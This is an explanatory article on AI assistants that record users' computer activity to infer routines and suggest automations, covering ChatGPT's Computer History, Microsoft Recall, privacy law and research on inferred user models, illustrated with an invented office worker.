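# AI assistants that learn a user's routines and offer to automate them

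## What these features do and why companies build them

Several AI assistants can now take over computer work that a person does repeatedly, such as a weekly report or an expense claim. A few also record what the person does on a computer, use that record to find repeated tasks, and offer to turn one into a saved procedure that the assistant runs on its own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released such a feature, called Computer History, in August 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, have released features that do some of the same things.

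For decades, office programs have let users record keystrokes as macros, which replay them regardless of what is on the screen. In newer assistants, a language model writes the procedure in ordinary words and then follows it, so the assistant can continue even if a button has moved or a file has been renamed. This flexibility also means that the assistant can make a mistake and still appear to have finished the job.

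A routine is a sequence of steps that a user repeats with small variations. For example, Dana, an invented office worker, exports last week's invoices each Monday, puts the totals in a spreadsheet and emails it to a client's finance contact. She did this the same way on 10 of 12 Mondays. On one of the other two, she held back a disputed invoice, and on the other she wrote to a stand-in because the contact was on leave. Both times she used knowledge that doesn't appear in the steps themselves, and most of the difficulty in automating the job comes from the need for such knowledge.

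### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in software, such as clicking, sending or editing, as well as answering questions. A chatbot can explain to Dana how to total a column, while an agent can open the spreadsheet and total it. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026, is an agent. It works across connected apps and files and produces finished documents and spreadsheets, according to *ChatGPT Business* (2026), OpenAI's change log for business customers. On a desktop computer, it can also operate ordinary programs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of finding the over-budget categories in a spreadsheet.

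A skill is a reusable set of instructions, usually a text file, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. In Anthropic's version, it is a folder containing at least one file, called skill.md. The file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 200, followed by the instructions. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, Claude uses the description to decide when the skill applies and reads the instructions only if it needs them, so a vague description can keep Claude from using a good skill. Larger skills add reference documents or small programs, but Dana's would probably fit on half a page.

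An automation is a skill or prompt that runs on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone having to ask each time. Dana could run her invoice skill herself every Monday, or she could turn it into an automation by scheduling it for nine o'clock. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since 25 August 2026 to have ChatGPT act when a Gmail message arrives or when someone posts in a channel on Slack, the office chat program.

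Memory is text that an assistant saves and reads back in later sessions. Without it, an assistant starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones, which MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* compares to Groundhog Day. Personal context is a broader term for everything an assistant holds about one user, whether from chats, files, connected apps or recorded activity.

The user stated some of that context outright. The rest is inferred context, which the assistant concluded from the user's behaviour. For example, Dana might type the name of the client's finance contact, or the assistant might infer it from a run of emails. The inference may be wrong without Dana having any reason to notice. Assistants are using more inferred context even in plain chat. On 25 June 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory for business customers so that it draws on past chats as well as details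 that someone saved by hand.

### Told, shown or inferred

A routine can reach an assistant in three ways: the user describes it, the user demonstrates it, or the assistant infers it from activity.

Describing a routine in words is the oldest way to teach it to an assistant, and still the most widely available. Anthropic lets people on every Claude plan, including the free one, write a skill by hand. Google added skills to Gemini on 30 September 2026 to replace its earlier "gems"; Tokuno (2026), in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*, describes them as reusable custom instructions. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks also start from a description of what to watch for and what to do about it. In each case, the user has to know the steps and put them into words, including steps so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them. Sood (2026) complains in *Forget prompts* that a person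 can explain the same task repeatedly and the AI can still miss a step.

Demonstrating a task avoids some of that. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI released Record & Replay for Codex, its agent for software work. The user starts a recording on a Mac, does the job once and stops, and Codex drafts a skill from the recording. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* recommends this for work that is repetitive, depends on the user's preferences, or is easier to show than to describe, such as filing an expense or booking a parking space. Anthropic released "Teach Claude a skill" in July. The user records the screen for up to about ten minutes, with optional narration, and Claude then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic encourages narration because it can explain things the screen doesn't show, "like why you skip a step". With both products, the user chooses which job to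 turn into a skill before recording it, and knows when the recording is running.

OpenAI's Computer History feature lets ChatGPT learn from everything a person does on the computer and "suggest skills and automations based on how you use your computer", according to Ari Weinstein, who leads OpenAI's work on computer use. Europa Press' *ChatGPT registrará el uso del ordenador de los usuarios* (2026) reproduces his announcement of 13 August. The feature logs clicks, typing, shortcuts and app switches from the apps and websites that the user includes, and turns them into a timeline of short summaries. IT Brief New Zealand reported that some entries come with a suggested skill or automation based on repeated work. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "may" make such suggestions, in the wording of 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, and neither OpenAI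 nor the early coverage gives a figure for how often it does.

The feature is off by default. It launched on the Mac for the paid Pro, Business and Enterprise tiers. In Business and Enterprise, an administrator must allow it before a member can switch it on. OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom at launch and added them a week later.

Some uses fall between demonstration and inference. The MacStories reviewer was most interested in being able to finish a job and then type, "I just did X. Turn it into a skill." The user picks the routine, as in a demonstration, but only after doing it, and the assistant works from a record it was already keeping. OpenAI's dots, always-on agents introduced on 29 September 2026, sit between description and inference. The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps to it and defines what it may do on its own. On 2 December,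 OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and advertised, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot infers this opportunity from a one-off purchase rather than a routine.

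The three ways give the assistant different material about Dana's job. If she describes the job, she will most likely describe an ordinary Monday and include the disputed invoice only if she remembers it. If she records one of the 12 Mondays, picked at random, it has a five in six chance of being ordinary, and the skill will then omit the exceptions unless she mentions them aloud. A record of all 12 Mondays contains both exceptions, an advantage of inference that the marketing for these products barely mentions. But the record may not include the reason for an exception. If Dana learned of the dispute by telephone, the assistant has only an invoice that was there one week but missing from the total, which looks the same as a mistake.

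### The Gemini string

Google may be developing a similar feature. On 2 December, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini could soon proactively create skills based on your past chats*, reported finding the interface text "Gemini created this skill based on your previous chats" in version 17.80.13 of the Google app for Android. They think the notice would appear when a user opens or invokes a skill that Gemini had created unprompted from tasks, preferences or instructions that recur across past chats.

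The only evidence for the feature is one sentence in unreleased code. Google may never ship it, and the two reporters found no way to turn it on. The sentence also suggests that Gemini would work from chats, a narrower source than Computer History uses, so it would detect Dana's Monday routine only if she had been asking Gemini for help with it.

No one outside Google knows whether users would review such a skill before it took effect. The wording leaves this unclear, because a notice that Gemini "created" a skill would be true whether or not the user had approved it first. Review matters more for Gemini than it might elsewhere, because Gemini can already apply any saved skill it selects as relevant, without the user calling on it. If Google let skills take effect without review, an instruction the user had never read could shape an answer. Gangwar and AssembleDebug expect Google to include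 a review step, but they are guessing based on what would make sense.

### The case for inferring routines

Companies could have stopped at demonstration, which is simpler and far less intrusive. The argument for going on to inference has two parts.

One reason companies build these features is that people do not know what to ask an assistant for. In 2025, OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily digest that ChatGPT compiled from a user's chats and connected apps. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote at the time, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, that people using a chat window still had to understand what the AI could do and give it specific instructions, and that most agents also needed someone to tell them what to do. Siegler, an investor and blogger who had been testing the new assistants, found the same problem a year later. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes a "blank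 page" problem, in which people do not know where to begin and may feel so overwhelmed by being able to ask for anything that they ask for nothing. According to Siegler, many people try one idea from a friend and are left with little more than a demo. An assistant that pointed to a task they already do every week would give them a place to start.

The other part is interruption. The MacStories reviewer argued that many possible automations are never built because people have deadlines, and stopping to build a skill breaks their flow. Dana is most aware of how tedious the invoice job is on Monday morning, when the client is waiting for the file and stopping would be most disruptive. Once she has sent it, she has other work to do. The time saved each week is small and only adds up over months.

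Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on impressions rather than a count of how many useful automations go unbuilt. Simo was promoting a product. Siegler drew on personal use and conversations with readers. The MacStories reviewer had used Computer History for a few hours and said it remained to be seen how well it would turn work into skills.

The two arguments also support different products. To solve the interruption problem, an assistant only needs a record that it can go back to when the user says "turn that into a skill". Only the blank-page argument is a reason for offers, meaning unrequested suggestions to help or to automate something. That argument is weakest for a job like Dana's, which she knows she does every week. It is stronger for routines that people don't recognise as routines, perhaps because they do them once a quarter or a little at a time between other tasks. However,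 those routines also leave the fewest repetitions in a record.

Companies also have a commercial reason to build these features. Siegler thinks unprompted suggestions keep people using an assistant after they run out of their first idea for it, but warns in the same essay that people will switch the service off if the suggestions are too frequent or reveal too much knowledge of the user. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has reason to make suggestions and some reason to limit them. How much it limits them will depend on how quickly annoyed users leave.

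### The job from recording to running

An assistant that goes all the way from watching to acting has seven things to do, in this order:

1. Record. The assistant stores what Dana does: the export, the spreadsheet, the email.
2. Infer. It turns those events into statements about her work, for instance that a certain person is the client's finance contact.
3. Find routines. It matches one Monday against another and has to decide whether the two odd ones belong with the rest.
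4. Offer. It suggests the automation to Dana, or judges that the suggestion isn't worth her attention.
5. Write the skill. It sets out the steps, the inputs that change each week and, if it has understood them, the exceptions.
6. Set authority. Authority is what the user has permitted the agent to do without asking again. Dana might let it fill in the spreadsheet and draft the email, and keep the sending for herself.
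7. Run. On Monday the agent does the job, possibly with nobody watching.

When Dana describes a routine, the process starts at the fifth step. When she demonstrates one, the assistant needs a short recording first, but she has already found and chosen the routine herself. Only a routine that the assistant infers goes through all seven steps, and an early error can persist to the end. Suppose the assistant recorded the Monday when Dana wrote to the stand-in, and concluded that the client had a new finance contact. The skill would then name the wrong person. Reading it quickly, Dana would recognise the name and approve the skill, and the client's invoice totals would go to the stand-in every week until somebody noticed.

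## Recording what the user does

An assistant can record computer work as screenshots or as a log of actions. Chronicle, a research preview for Codex that OpenAI released in April 2026, took screenshots. Its replacement, Computer History, logs interaction events, such as clicks and typing, together with the text that the app exposes around them. The method determines how much the assistant can learn about Dana's invoice job and how much personal information a thief could get from the record.

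### Chronicle

OpenAI built Chronicle so that people would have to explain less to Codex. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature for developers* gives the example of a developer who could ask for help with an error message without copying it out, because Codex could find the message in a summary of what had recently been on the screen.

Chronicle captured the screen as the user worked and kept the images in a temporary folder on the Mac. From time to time it started a Codex session in the background to summarise recent activity. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for the preview, this session could process selected screenshots, the text in them, the timing and the paths of local files. OpenAI's servers processed the data and sent the summaries back to the Mac as text files for Codex to read later. If a summary mentioned a document or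 a Slack thread that would answer a question better, Codex could open that source directly.

OpenAI said it did not train models on the screenshots, and did not keep them on its servers after processing unless the law required it to. Chronicle deleted images from the Mac after six hours, but only while it was running, so switching it off may have left the most recent images there.

OpenAI also warned that the background agents Chronicle used to process screenshots quickly used up rate limits, the caps on how much a subscriber can use Codex. Only Pro subscribers with a Mac could try Chronicle, and it wasn't available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. It was still a preview when OpenAI retired it.

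### One Monday in Computer History

Computer History reads text from the macOS accessibility system, which exists so that screen readers and similar tools can describe an app to someone who can't see it. Apps supply this system with text such as window titles, button names and the contents of fields. Because Computer History takes no pictures of the screen, it doesn't need the Mac's screen-recording permission, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

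Suppose Dana has switched the feature on and does her Monday invoice job, starting on an accounting website. The ChatGPT app logs each click and piece of typing. *Dear diary*, a guide from the security company Kaspersky, cites tests in which digital forensics researchers got about 3,500 events from two hours of normal use. At that rate, a 20-minute invoice job would produce nearly 600 events.

The app keeps the event files in a part of the Mac's storage that other apps can't open without specific permission. It periodically sends events to OpenAI's servers, where a temporary Codex session turns them into a summary. OpenAI says it does not use the events for training, and does not keep them after they are summarized unless the law requires it to.

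On the Mac, the event files last for up to 48 hours. MacStories reported that the app deletes them after 48 hours, but Kaspersky wrote that the app deletes them once the summary is ready. Anyone who wants to check a summary against the events behind it may therefore have two days to do so, or no time at all.

Each summary covers about ten minutes and is saved as a plain-text file on the Mac. The record of Dana's job would therefore be split across two or three files, perhaps with the export in one and the email in another.

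The MacStories reviewer published parts of one such file, made while they were writing the review. It began with a title, a description and a list of the apps in use. A paragraph on what the reviewer had done followed, then a list of context that ChatGPT had picked out as important and not obvious, including the name of a colleague the reviewer had briefly messaged. The rest was a detailed account of the ten minutes. The whole file was just under 700 words long. At that rate, an eight-hour day at the computer would produce 48 files and more than 30,000 words.

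The reviewer had queued a screenshot for upload, and the summary included a careful note that the log showed no completed upload. The summary also described the reviewer's visit to ChatGPT's settings as "likely related" to the article. That was a sensible guess, since the article was about a ChatGPT feature, but it means the assistant is already interpreting behaviour when it writes the summary, well before it looks for routines.

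Once the events are gone, the summary is the only record of what happened. If Dana held back a disputed invoice on Monday but the summary described her as removing a duplicate, nothing in Computer History would show the mistake by Thursday.

ChatGPT lists the summaries in a timeline, where Dana can open or delete them. A suggested skill may also appear there. When she later asks about her work, the app adds the relevant summaries to her question and sends them to OpenAI. In the review, this worked well for simple questions. ChatGPT correctly described the day's work and the conversation with the colleague. Codex also found the draft of the article and sent it to that colleague as a file, as the reviewer wanted. These were a few trials by one person, and none required ChatGPT to recognise a repeated task.

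### Images or events

Event logs are well suited to learning a routine because they list actions in order. A log can record that Dana clicked "Export" and then switched to the spreadsheet. A model working from screenshots has to infer the click by comparing one picture with the next, and it may miss anything that happened in between.

Events are limited to what apps expose as text. According to Kaspersky, Computer History can log the title and description of a video the user watches, but not the pictures. When the user looks through photos, it gets only the file and folder names. From a video call, it gets only the window title, unless live captions put what people say on the screen as text.

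Office work has visual content too. Suppose Dana's colleagues mark disputed invoices by colouring the row red. A screenshot would show the colour, but an event log probably wouldn't. A scanned invoice may appear in the log only as a file name, and a program running on another computer through a remote-desktop window may appear as little more than the window's title. In these cases, an assistant working from events could learn every step but miss what Dana was looking at when she decided what to do.

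Events can also include things a screenshot would probably miss. According to Kaspersky, Computer History reads text in a field as the user types it. If Dana types an angry sentence to the client and deletes it before sending, the sentence may still end up in the log.

Neither method records the reason for a click, such as why Dana left an invoice out of the total. The assistant might find the reason elsewhere in the record, such as in an email she read an hour earlier about a dispute over the invoice, but only if she lets it record her email. The apps she has most reason to keep private often contain this kind of explanation.

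Events are probably a better basis than images for learning a routine in ordinary office software, and they leave out much of the private material that happens to be on the screen. They are still very revealing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, called the change from images to events a deliberate correction, but pointed out that the memory files are still unencrypted, as they were in Chronicle.

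### Where the record goes

Computer History stores its files on the Mac, but their contents also go to OpenAI. Its servers receive the events to write the summary, and later receive the summaries when ChatGPT uses them to answer a question. The first transfer happens even if Dana never asks ChatGPT about that morning. After the second transfer, according to Kaspersky, OpenAI stores the summaries under the same rules as her chats. Deleting the file from the Mac presumably doesn't delete that copy.

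If the processing happens on a server, a large model can write the summaries and the user doesn't need a powerful computer. Processing on the user's computer would keep the raw record private, but the model would have to be small enough to run there, and fewer people would own a suitable machine.

Any program running under the same user account can read the files that come back to the Mac. OpenAI warns of this, as Notebookcheck reported. The main danger is an infostealer, malware that searches a computer for useful data and sends it to criminals. Kaspersky, which sells software against such malware, writes that infostealers for the Mac have multiplied in the past two years. It also says the summaries contain no passwords or card numbers but probably enough detail for a convincing fake email from the boss with an urgent request. Dana's files would be especially useful for fraud, because a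 criminal could learn from them who handles invoices at the client, what day the totals arrive and how she usually words the message.

OpenAI has had a similar problem before. In 2024, the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that the ChatGPT app for the Mac kept conversations in plain text, and wrote a small program that displayed them outside the app. OpenAI changed this in an update after The Verge contacted it, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024). Computer History uses plain text by design, which lets Dana read the files in any text editor and see exactly what ChatGPT has concluded about her morning. But an app could decrypt the files and show her the same text without leaving them open to every other program.

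### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots so that people can search for things they saw earlier, in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default. Testers soon found that it stored the screenshots alongside a large plain-text database of the user's activity. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) described the database as "trivially easy" to steal. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that even accounts without administrator rights could open it, TechPowerUp reported. Recall had also captured credit card and social security numbers.

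On 7 June 2024 Microsoft made Recall opt-in, added encryption and required users to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. It then decided the feature still wasn't ready and moved it to the Insider Program, its scheme for testing unfinished versions of Windows. The general release began in April 2025. By then Recall also filtered out some sensitive content, such as financial information, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that users could control when Recall took screenshots.

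Encryption did not end the criticism. In 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that copies Recall data. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* explains that the weakness comes after the user signs in, when Windows has to decrypt the data to show it, and that Hagenah has no complaint about the encryption itself. The tool, which needs only a standard user account, prompts the user to sign in with Windows Hello and then copies what Windows has decrypted. Microsoft replied that this is within the expected security boundaries and isn't a vulnerability, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*.

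Microsoft is right that malware running under a user's account can generally do much of what the user can, but Recall makes such malware more useful to attackers because it gathers months of activity in one place. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* reports that hackers have already written code to copy Recall's screenshots and send them to a remote server.

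Recall therefore shows that encryption helps less than people might hope, though it still forces a thief to wait for the user to sign in or trick them into it. Computer History's memory files don't present even that obstacle. OpenAI avoided two of Microsoft's original mistakes by making the feature opt-in from the start and not storing screenshots, but it did not adopt encryption, Microsoft's remedy for the third.

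Recall processes its screenshots on the PC, which requires recent hardware, and GeekWire put the share of Windows 11 computers that can run it at under 10%. In October 2026 Microsoft was testing a tool called Context Vault, which TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes as a reined-in alternative. Simões (2026), in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada*, wrote that the new tool resembles Recall but drops the constant monitoring. On 9 November, the German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Windows 11* (2026) that Microsoft apparently wants to release Recall more widely after making some changes. Both reports may concern the same project, or Microsoft may be keeping Recall and building a more limited tool alongside it.

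### What the user can control

Dana turns on Computer History in ChatGPT's settings, where Memories must also be on, and then approves a series of macOS permission requests. She can pause it from the menu bar at any time. She can delete a single entry, the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the whole history. Computer History never records private browsing windows, and it doesn't read password fields that show dots instead of letters.

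Dana can also limit which apps and websites Computer History covers, by listing either those to exclude or the only ones to record. If she uses an exclude list, the feature records anything she forgets to put on it. The MacStories reviewer first excluded three places where a Mac keeps passwords, and expected to add others after seeing what the feature had already collected from them. Kaspersky suggests checking the settings at least twice a week for sources the user forgot to exclude.

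An include list is safer, because anything Dana forgets to list isn't recorded. For the invoice job she would need only the accounting website, the spreadsheet program and her email. But she can write that list only because she already knows which routine she wants to automate. The main reason to infer routines is to find ones the user hasn't noticed, and for that ChatGPT has to record widely.

Deciding how long to keep records involves a similar conflict. Event files last two days at most, so to compare one Monday with the next, an assistant has to use summaries, which stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. It would need at least six months of summaries to have three examples of a report that someone writes once a quarter, and a thief who got into the computer would find those summaries too.

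OpenAI kept data for shorter periods in Atlas, its web browser, which also summarised the pages that people visited. Atlas filtered out passwords, medical records and financial information, and produced no summaries for certain sensitive sites. OpenAI deleted the page contents as soon as Atlas had summarised them. It deleted the summaries within seven days, after using them to update memories that the user could view. OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026, the same month it released Computer History. The Atlas approach would help with Dana's weekly job if the lasting memories included the steps each time. It would be less useful for checking whether two unusual Mondays belonged to the same routine, because the details would have been deleted.

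Enterprise administrators can allow Computer History by role, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). They could, for instance, allow it for the sales team but not the lawyers. On the day it launched Computer History, OpenAI introduced a rule that a person with several custom roles keeps a permission if any one of them grants it. If the rule covers Computer History, a lawyer who also belongs to a project team with access would have access too, so administrators should check how roles combine.

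OpenAI extended Computer History to Europe on 20 August 2026, so articles from the launch week, including Constantin's, are out of date where they describe it as unavailable there. OpenAI's release notes had listed no Windows version by 30 October, but in September OpenAI brought Appshots to Windows. Appshots sends ChatGPT a picture of one window along with the text that the app makes available, so OpenAI can already read app text on Windows when the user asks it to.

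### People who never agreed to it

Only Dana has these controls, although the client's finance contact's name, messages and perhaps holiday dates have passed through OpenAI's servers and are now in files on Dana's Mac. The contact probably doesn't know the files exist. In an example from Kaspersky, someone sets their messages to disappear after a while. The messaging app deletes them, but a summary of the conversation can remain on the other person's computer.

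OpenAI makes users responsible for getting other people's consent. It tells them to pause Computer History when communicating with anyone who hasn't expressly consented beforehand. The MacStories reviewer saw an alert during setup about audio and video calls, but doubted that many people would pause it, even though doing so takes only a click.

Email and chat may be a larger problem than calls. People use them throughout the day, and because they are mostly text, Computer History can record them in much more detail than a call without captions, for which the log contains little more than the window's title. If Dana followed the advice strictly, she would pause the recording each time she wrote to the finance contact, and ChatGPT would never learn the last step of the job. Otherwise, she would have to ask the contact, and everyone else who writes to her, for permission. Few people will do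 that, so the recording will usually include people who haven't agreed to it.

A better design would do part of this work for the user. For example, the app could replace other people's names and words with a general description before sending anything to a server. A description like "Emailed the totals to the client's finance contact" would be enough to find the routine. The assistant would still need the actual address when it wrote the skill, but it could ask Dana for it then.

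To protect other people's privacy, Kaspersky recommends limiting or disabling the feature for doctors, lawyers and anyone else with a professional duty of confidentiality.

### Data protection and monitoring at work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law on such records in the European Economic Area, and the UK has a very similar one. Neither applies to purely personal or household activities, so Dana can record her private correspondence at home without taking on the duties of a company. Her employer probably does have those duties when she uses the feature at work, because it chose to allow the feature and decided what it would be used for.

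The employer needs a legal basis for the recording, and Dana's decision to switch it on may not provide one. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person gives it freely, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. The employer could instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but it would have to show that it needs the recording for a genuine purpose and that the interests of the people in the record, including the finance contact, don't outweigh that purpose.

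The employer must also tell people that it is collecting data about them. This includes people who didn't supply the data themselves, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. The employer may collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as it needs it. Memory files that stay until someone deletes them could be kept longer than that, so the employer would have to set its own schedule for deleting them.

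If the recording is likely to create a high risk for people, the employer has to assess its effects in writing before the recording starts. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring and data about people in a weak position to object, such as employees. A company that turned on Computer History for a whole department would be unwise to skip the assessment.

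In the United States, recording laws vary by state. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they are part of, but California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential one. Legislators wrote these rules for telephone taps and intercepted messages, and it is less clear how they apply to text that an app reads from the user's own screen. New York State requires private employers that monitor their staff's email or internet use to give new employees written notice and have them acknowledge it.

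Computer History becomes ordinary monitoring if Dana's employer reads it, even though she may see it as her own assistant's notebook. An employer that manages her Mac can often open files on it, and the Computer History files need no password. Some of their contents could also reach the company through her chats. An Enterprise customer can obtain logs of its members' conversations through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, and those logs may include an answer in which ChatGPT describes what she did that morning.

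European human rights law limits what an employer may do with such access. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a man had lost his job after his employer read his private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. A company that offers Computer History to its staff should therefore tell them, before they switch it on, whether anyone else will read the files and in what circumstances.

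## Inferring how the user works

A summary of ten minutes at Dana's computer is of little use the following Monday. To help with next week's invoices, an assistant has to turn many such summaries into statements that stay true for longer, such as who the client's finance contact is. These statements make up the user model, and most of them are inferred context.

### From observations to propositions

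*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one way to build a user model. The system, a General User Model (GUM), stores what it infers as propositions, plain-English sentences about the user. Each proposition has a confidence score for how likely it is to be true.

GUM starts by taking a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can read images then writes down what was on the screen and what the user did. GUM can also take in emails, notifications or any other text. A filter then tries to remove anything the user wouldn't expect the system to keep.

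Next, a language model writes each proposition, first explaining what the observation suggests about the user, and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10. In one example, someone keeps switching between a paper they are writing and an ice cream video. The explanation is that they seem distracted, and the proposition is that they periodically look at ice cream recipes while writing. The model also adds a decay score, which estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date. That could be minutes for "the user is eating ice cream" or years for "the user is a doctoral student."

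GUM then searches its store for related propositions by matching shared words, favouring recent entries and avoiding results that nearly duplicate each other. A language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition.

If GUM finds a similar proposition, the language model reads the old and new versions, along with the evidence for each, and writes a revised one. In the example, the user later sends an ice cream recipe to a colleague during a meeting. The two propositions each have a confidence of 6, and GUM combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence instead. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays in the store for the user to see, but ordinary searches skip it.

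No formula sets the revised score. The language model chooses it, and in this example two incidents were enough for the maximum.

### Accuracy and calibration

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on email. Eighteen people each exported their last 200 emails, which GUM processed in order. Each person then marked 30 propositions as true or false. Ten came from the full system and the rest from two simpler versions, one that couldn't search its older propositions and one that couldn't search or revise them.

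Participants marked 76% of the full system's propositions as true, compared with 73% and 74% for the simpler versions. Searching and revising therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but they improved the confidence scores.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. Suppose an assistant writes ten propositions about its user, each with a confidence of 0.8. If eight are true, the scores are calibrated. If only five are true, the assistant is overconfident, and if all ten are, it is underconfident.

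The researchers measured this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each proposition and its outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. In Dana's case, the squared difference is 0.2², or 0.04, for each true proposition and 0.8², or 0.64, for each false one. With eight true and two false, the average is 0.16. With five of each, it is 0.34.

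On email, GUM scored 0.17, and the version that could revise but not search scored 0.36. Every proposition that GUM gave maximum confidence was true, and most of its error came from underconfidence. The researchers prefer underconfidence because an overconfident assistant may act on a false belief.

But a score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would get by giving every proposition the same confidence of 0.76, the overall share that were true.

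The second test was closer to Computer History. GUM took screenshots on five people's computers for five days, and participants judged 79% of a sample of its propositions to be true. The Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by always answering 0.5, though Shaikh and colleagues describe this result as calibrated too. The score is uncertain with only five participants, but it gives little reason to rely on GUM's confidence scores. If the underconfidence is similar from person to person, a developer could correct for it by raising the confidence scores.

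The accuracy figures also depend on what participants counted as true. Almost anyone would accept one proposition from the email test, that the person valued their privacy and was interested in how others used their personal information. One participant meant it as praise when they suggested using GUM instead of asking people for their zodiac signs, but people also tend to agree with horoscopes.

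### Four propositions about Dana

Suppose an assistant has recorded all 12 of Dana's Mondays, and she wrote to the stand-in on the ninth. The assistant might store the following propositions, with confidence scores invented for this example.

| Proposition | Confidence | Evidence from the 12 Mondays |
|---|---|---|
| Dana sends the sheet to the client's usual finance contact. | 0.9 | She did so on 11 Mondays and wrote to a stand-in on the ninth. |
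| Dana wants every invoice included. | 0.3 | She included every invoice on 11 Mondays and held one back on the other. |
| The client has a new finance contact. | 0.1 | The ninth Monday fits this, but on the next three she wrote to the usual contact. |
| Dana likes to do the invoices on Mondays. | 0.4 | She did them on all 12, but nothing in the record shows whether she likes to. |

Eleven Mondays fit each of the first two propositions, so a system that only counted would give both a confidence of about 0.92. But the record shows where Dana sent the sheet, whereas the system can only guess what she wants. Because that guess includes the word "every", a single deliberate exception would also make it false.

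The assistant could deal with the disputed invoice by revising the proposition to "Dana usually includes every invoice, but once left one out for an unknown reason." This is better than lowering the confidence, because the revised proposition is true and gives the assistant something to ask her about.

On the ninth Monday, the assistant had just seen Dana write to someone new and might reasonably have been 0.6 confident that this person was the new contact, but three weeks later the evidence was against it.

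### Predicting actions and explaining them

Another way to test a user model is to check how well it predicts what someone will do next. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) did this with a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, containing about 360,000 actions. They trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week.

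Each model predicted the person's next eight actions from their last 16 and its saved notes on earlier behaviour. About 17% of the predictions largely matched what the person did. Among the tenth of predictions in which the models were most confident, 26% did. Prediction is hard here because people can do thousands of different things on a phone. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the personal models averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash when it was given examples from the person's history. Dana's Monday job is probably more predictable than her phone use, but the study didn't cover office routines.

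In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GUM's screen recorder but tried to infer why people behave as they do. Their system groups observations from one day, infers the person's motives, and then looks for patterns across days.

Nine people gave a total of 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, to statements from the new system and from GUM. The new system's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for GUM's. They averaged 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72 for GUM's. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily have missed a real loss.

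In a separate test, 12 people rated actions that an agent proposed for their own tasks. On a seven-point scale for how well the proposals addressed their underlying needs, they gave those based on inferred motives 4.60 and those based on the immediate task 3.84. They rated the two kinds equally useful for the task itself. For a job like Dana's, where the need is obvious, an assistant may gain little from guessing at motives.

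### Mistaking one person for another

An assistant can attach a true fact to the wrong person or thing, an error called a wrong referent. If the client has one Anna in finance and another in sales, the assistant might record the sales Anna's email address as the finance Anna's. Dana could easily miss this because the name and the address are both real.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested how easily facts about different people get mixed up by putting 13,435 facts from ten conversations into one memory store and asking questions about the speakers. When a speaker shared a name with someone in another conversation, 54% of the prompts given to the model contained a fact from a conversation the speaker wasn't part of. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30%. A stray fact in the prompt doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but the model then has to identify whom it is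 about.

An assistant can also mistake someone else's activity for the user's. In GUM's email test, one participant had received a phishing email, and GUM inferred with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in the email's subject.

Dana's screen also shows a lot of other people's work, in emails, shared documents and video calls. If a colleague writes that they are chasing a late payment, the assistant might record this as Dana's task. She would probably notice the mistake if she saw the entry, because she wouldn't recognise the task.

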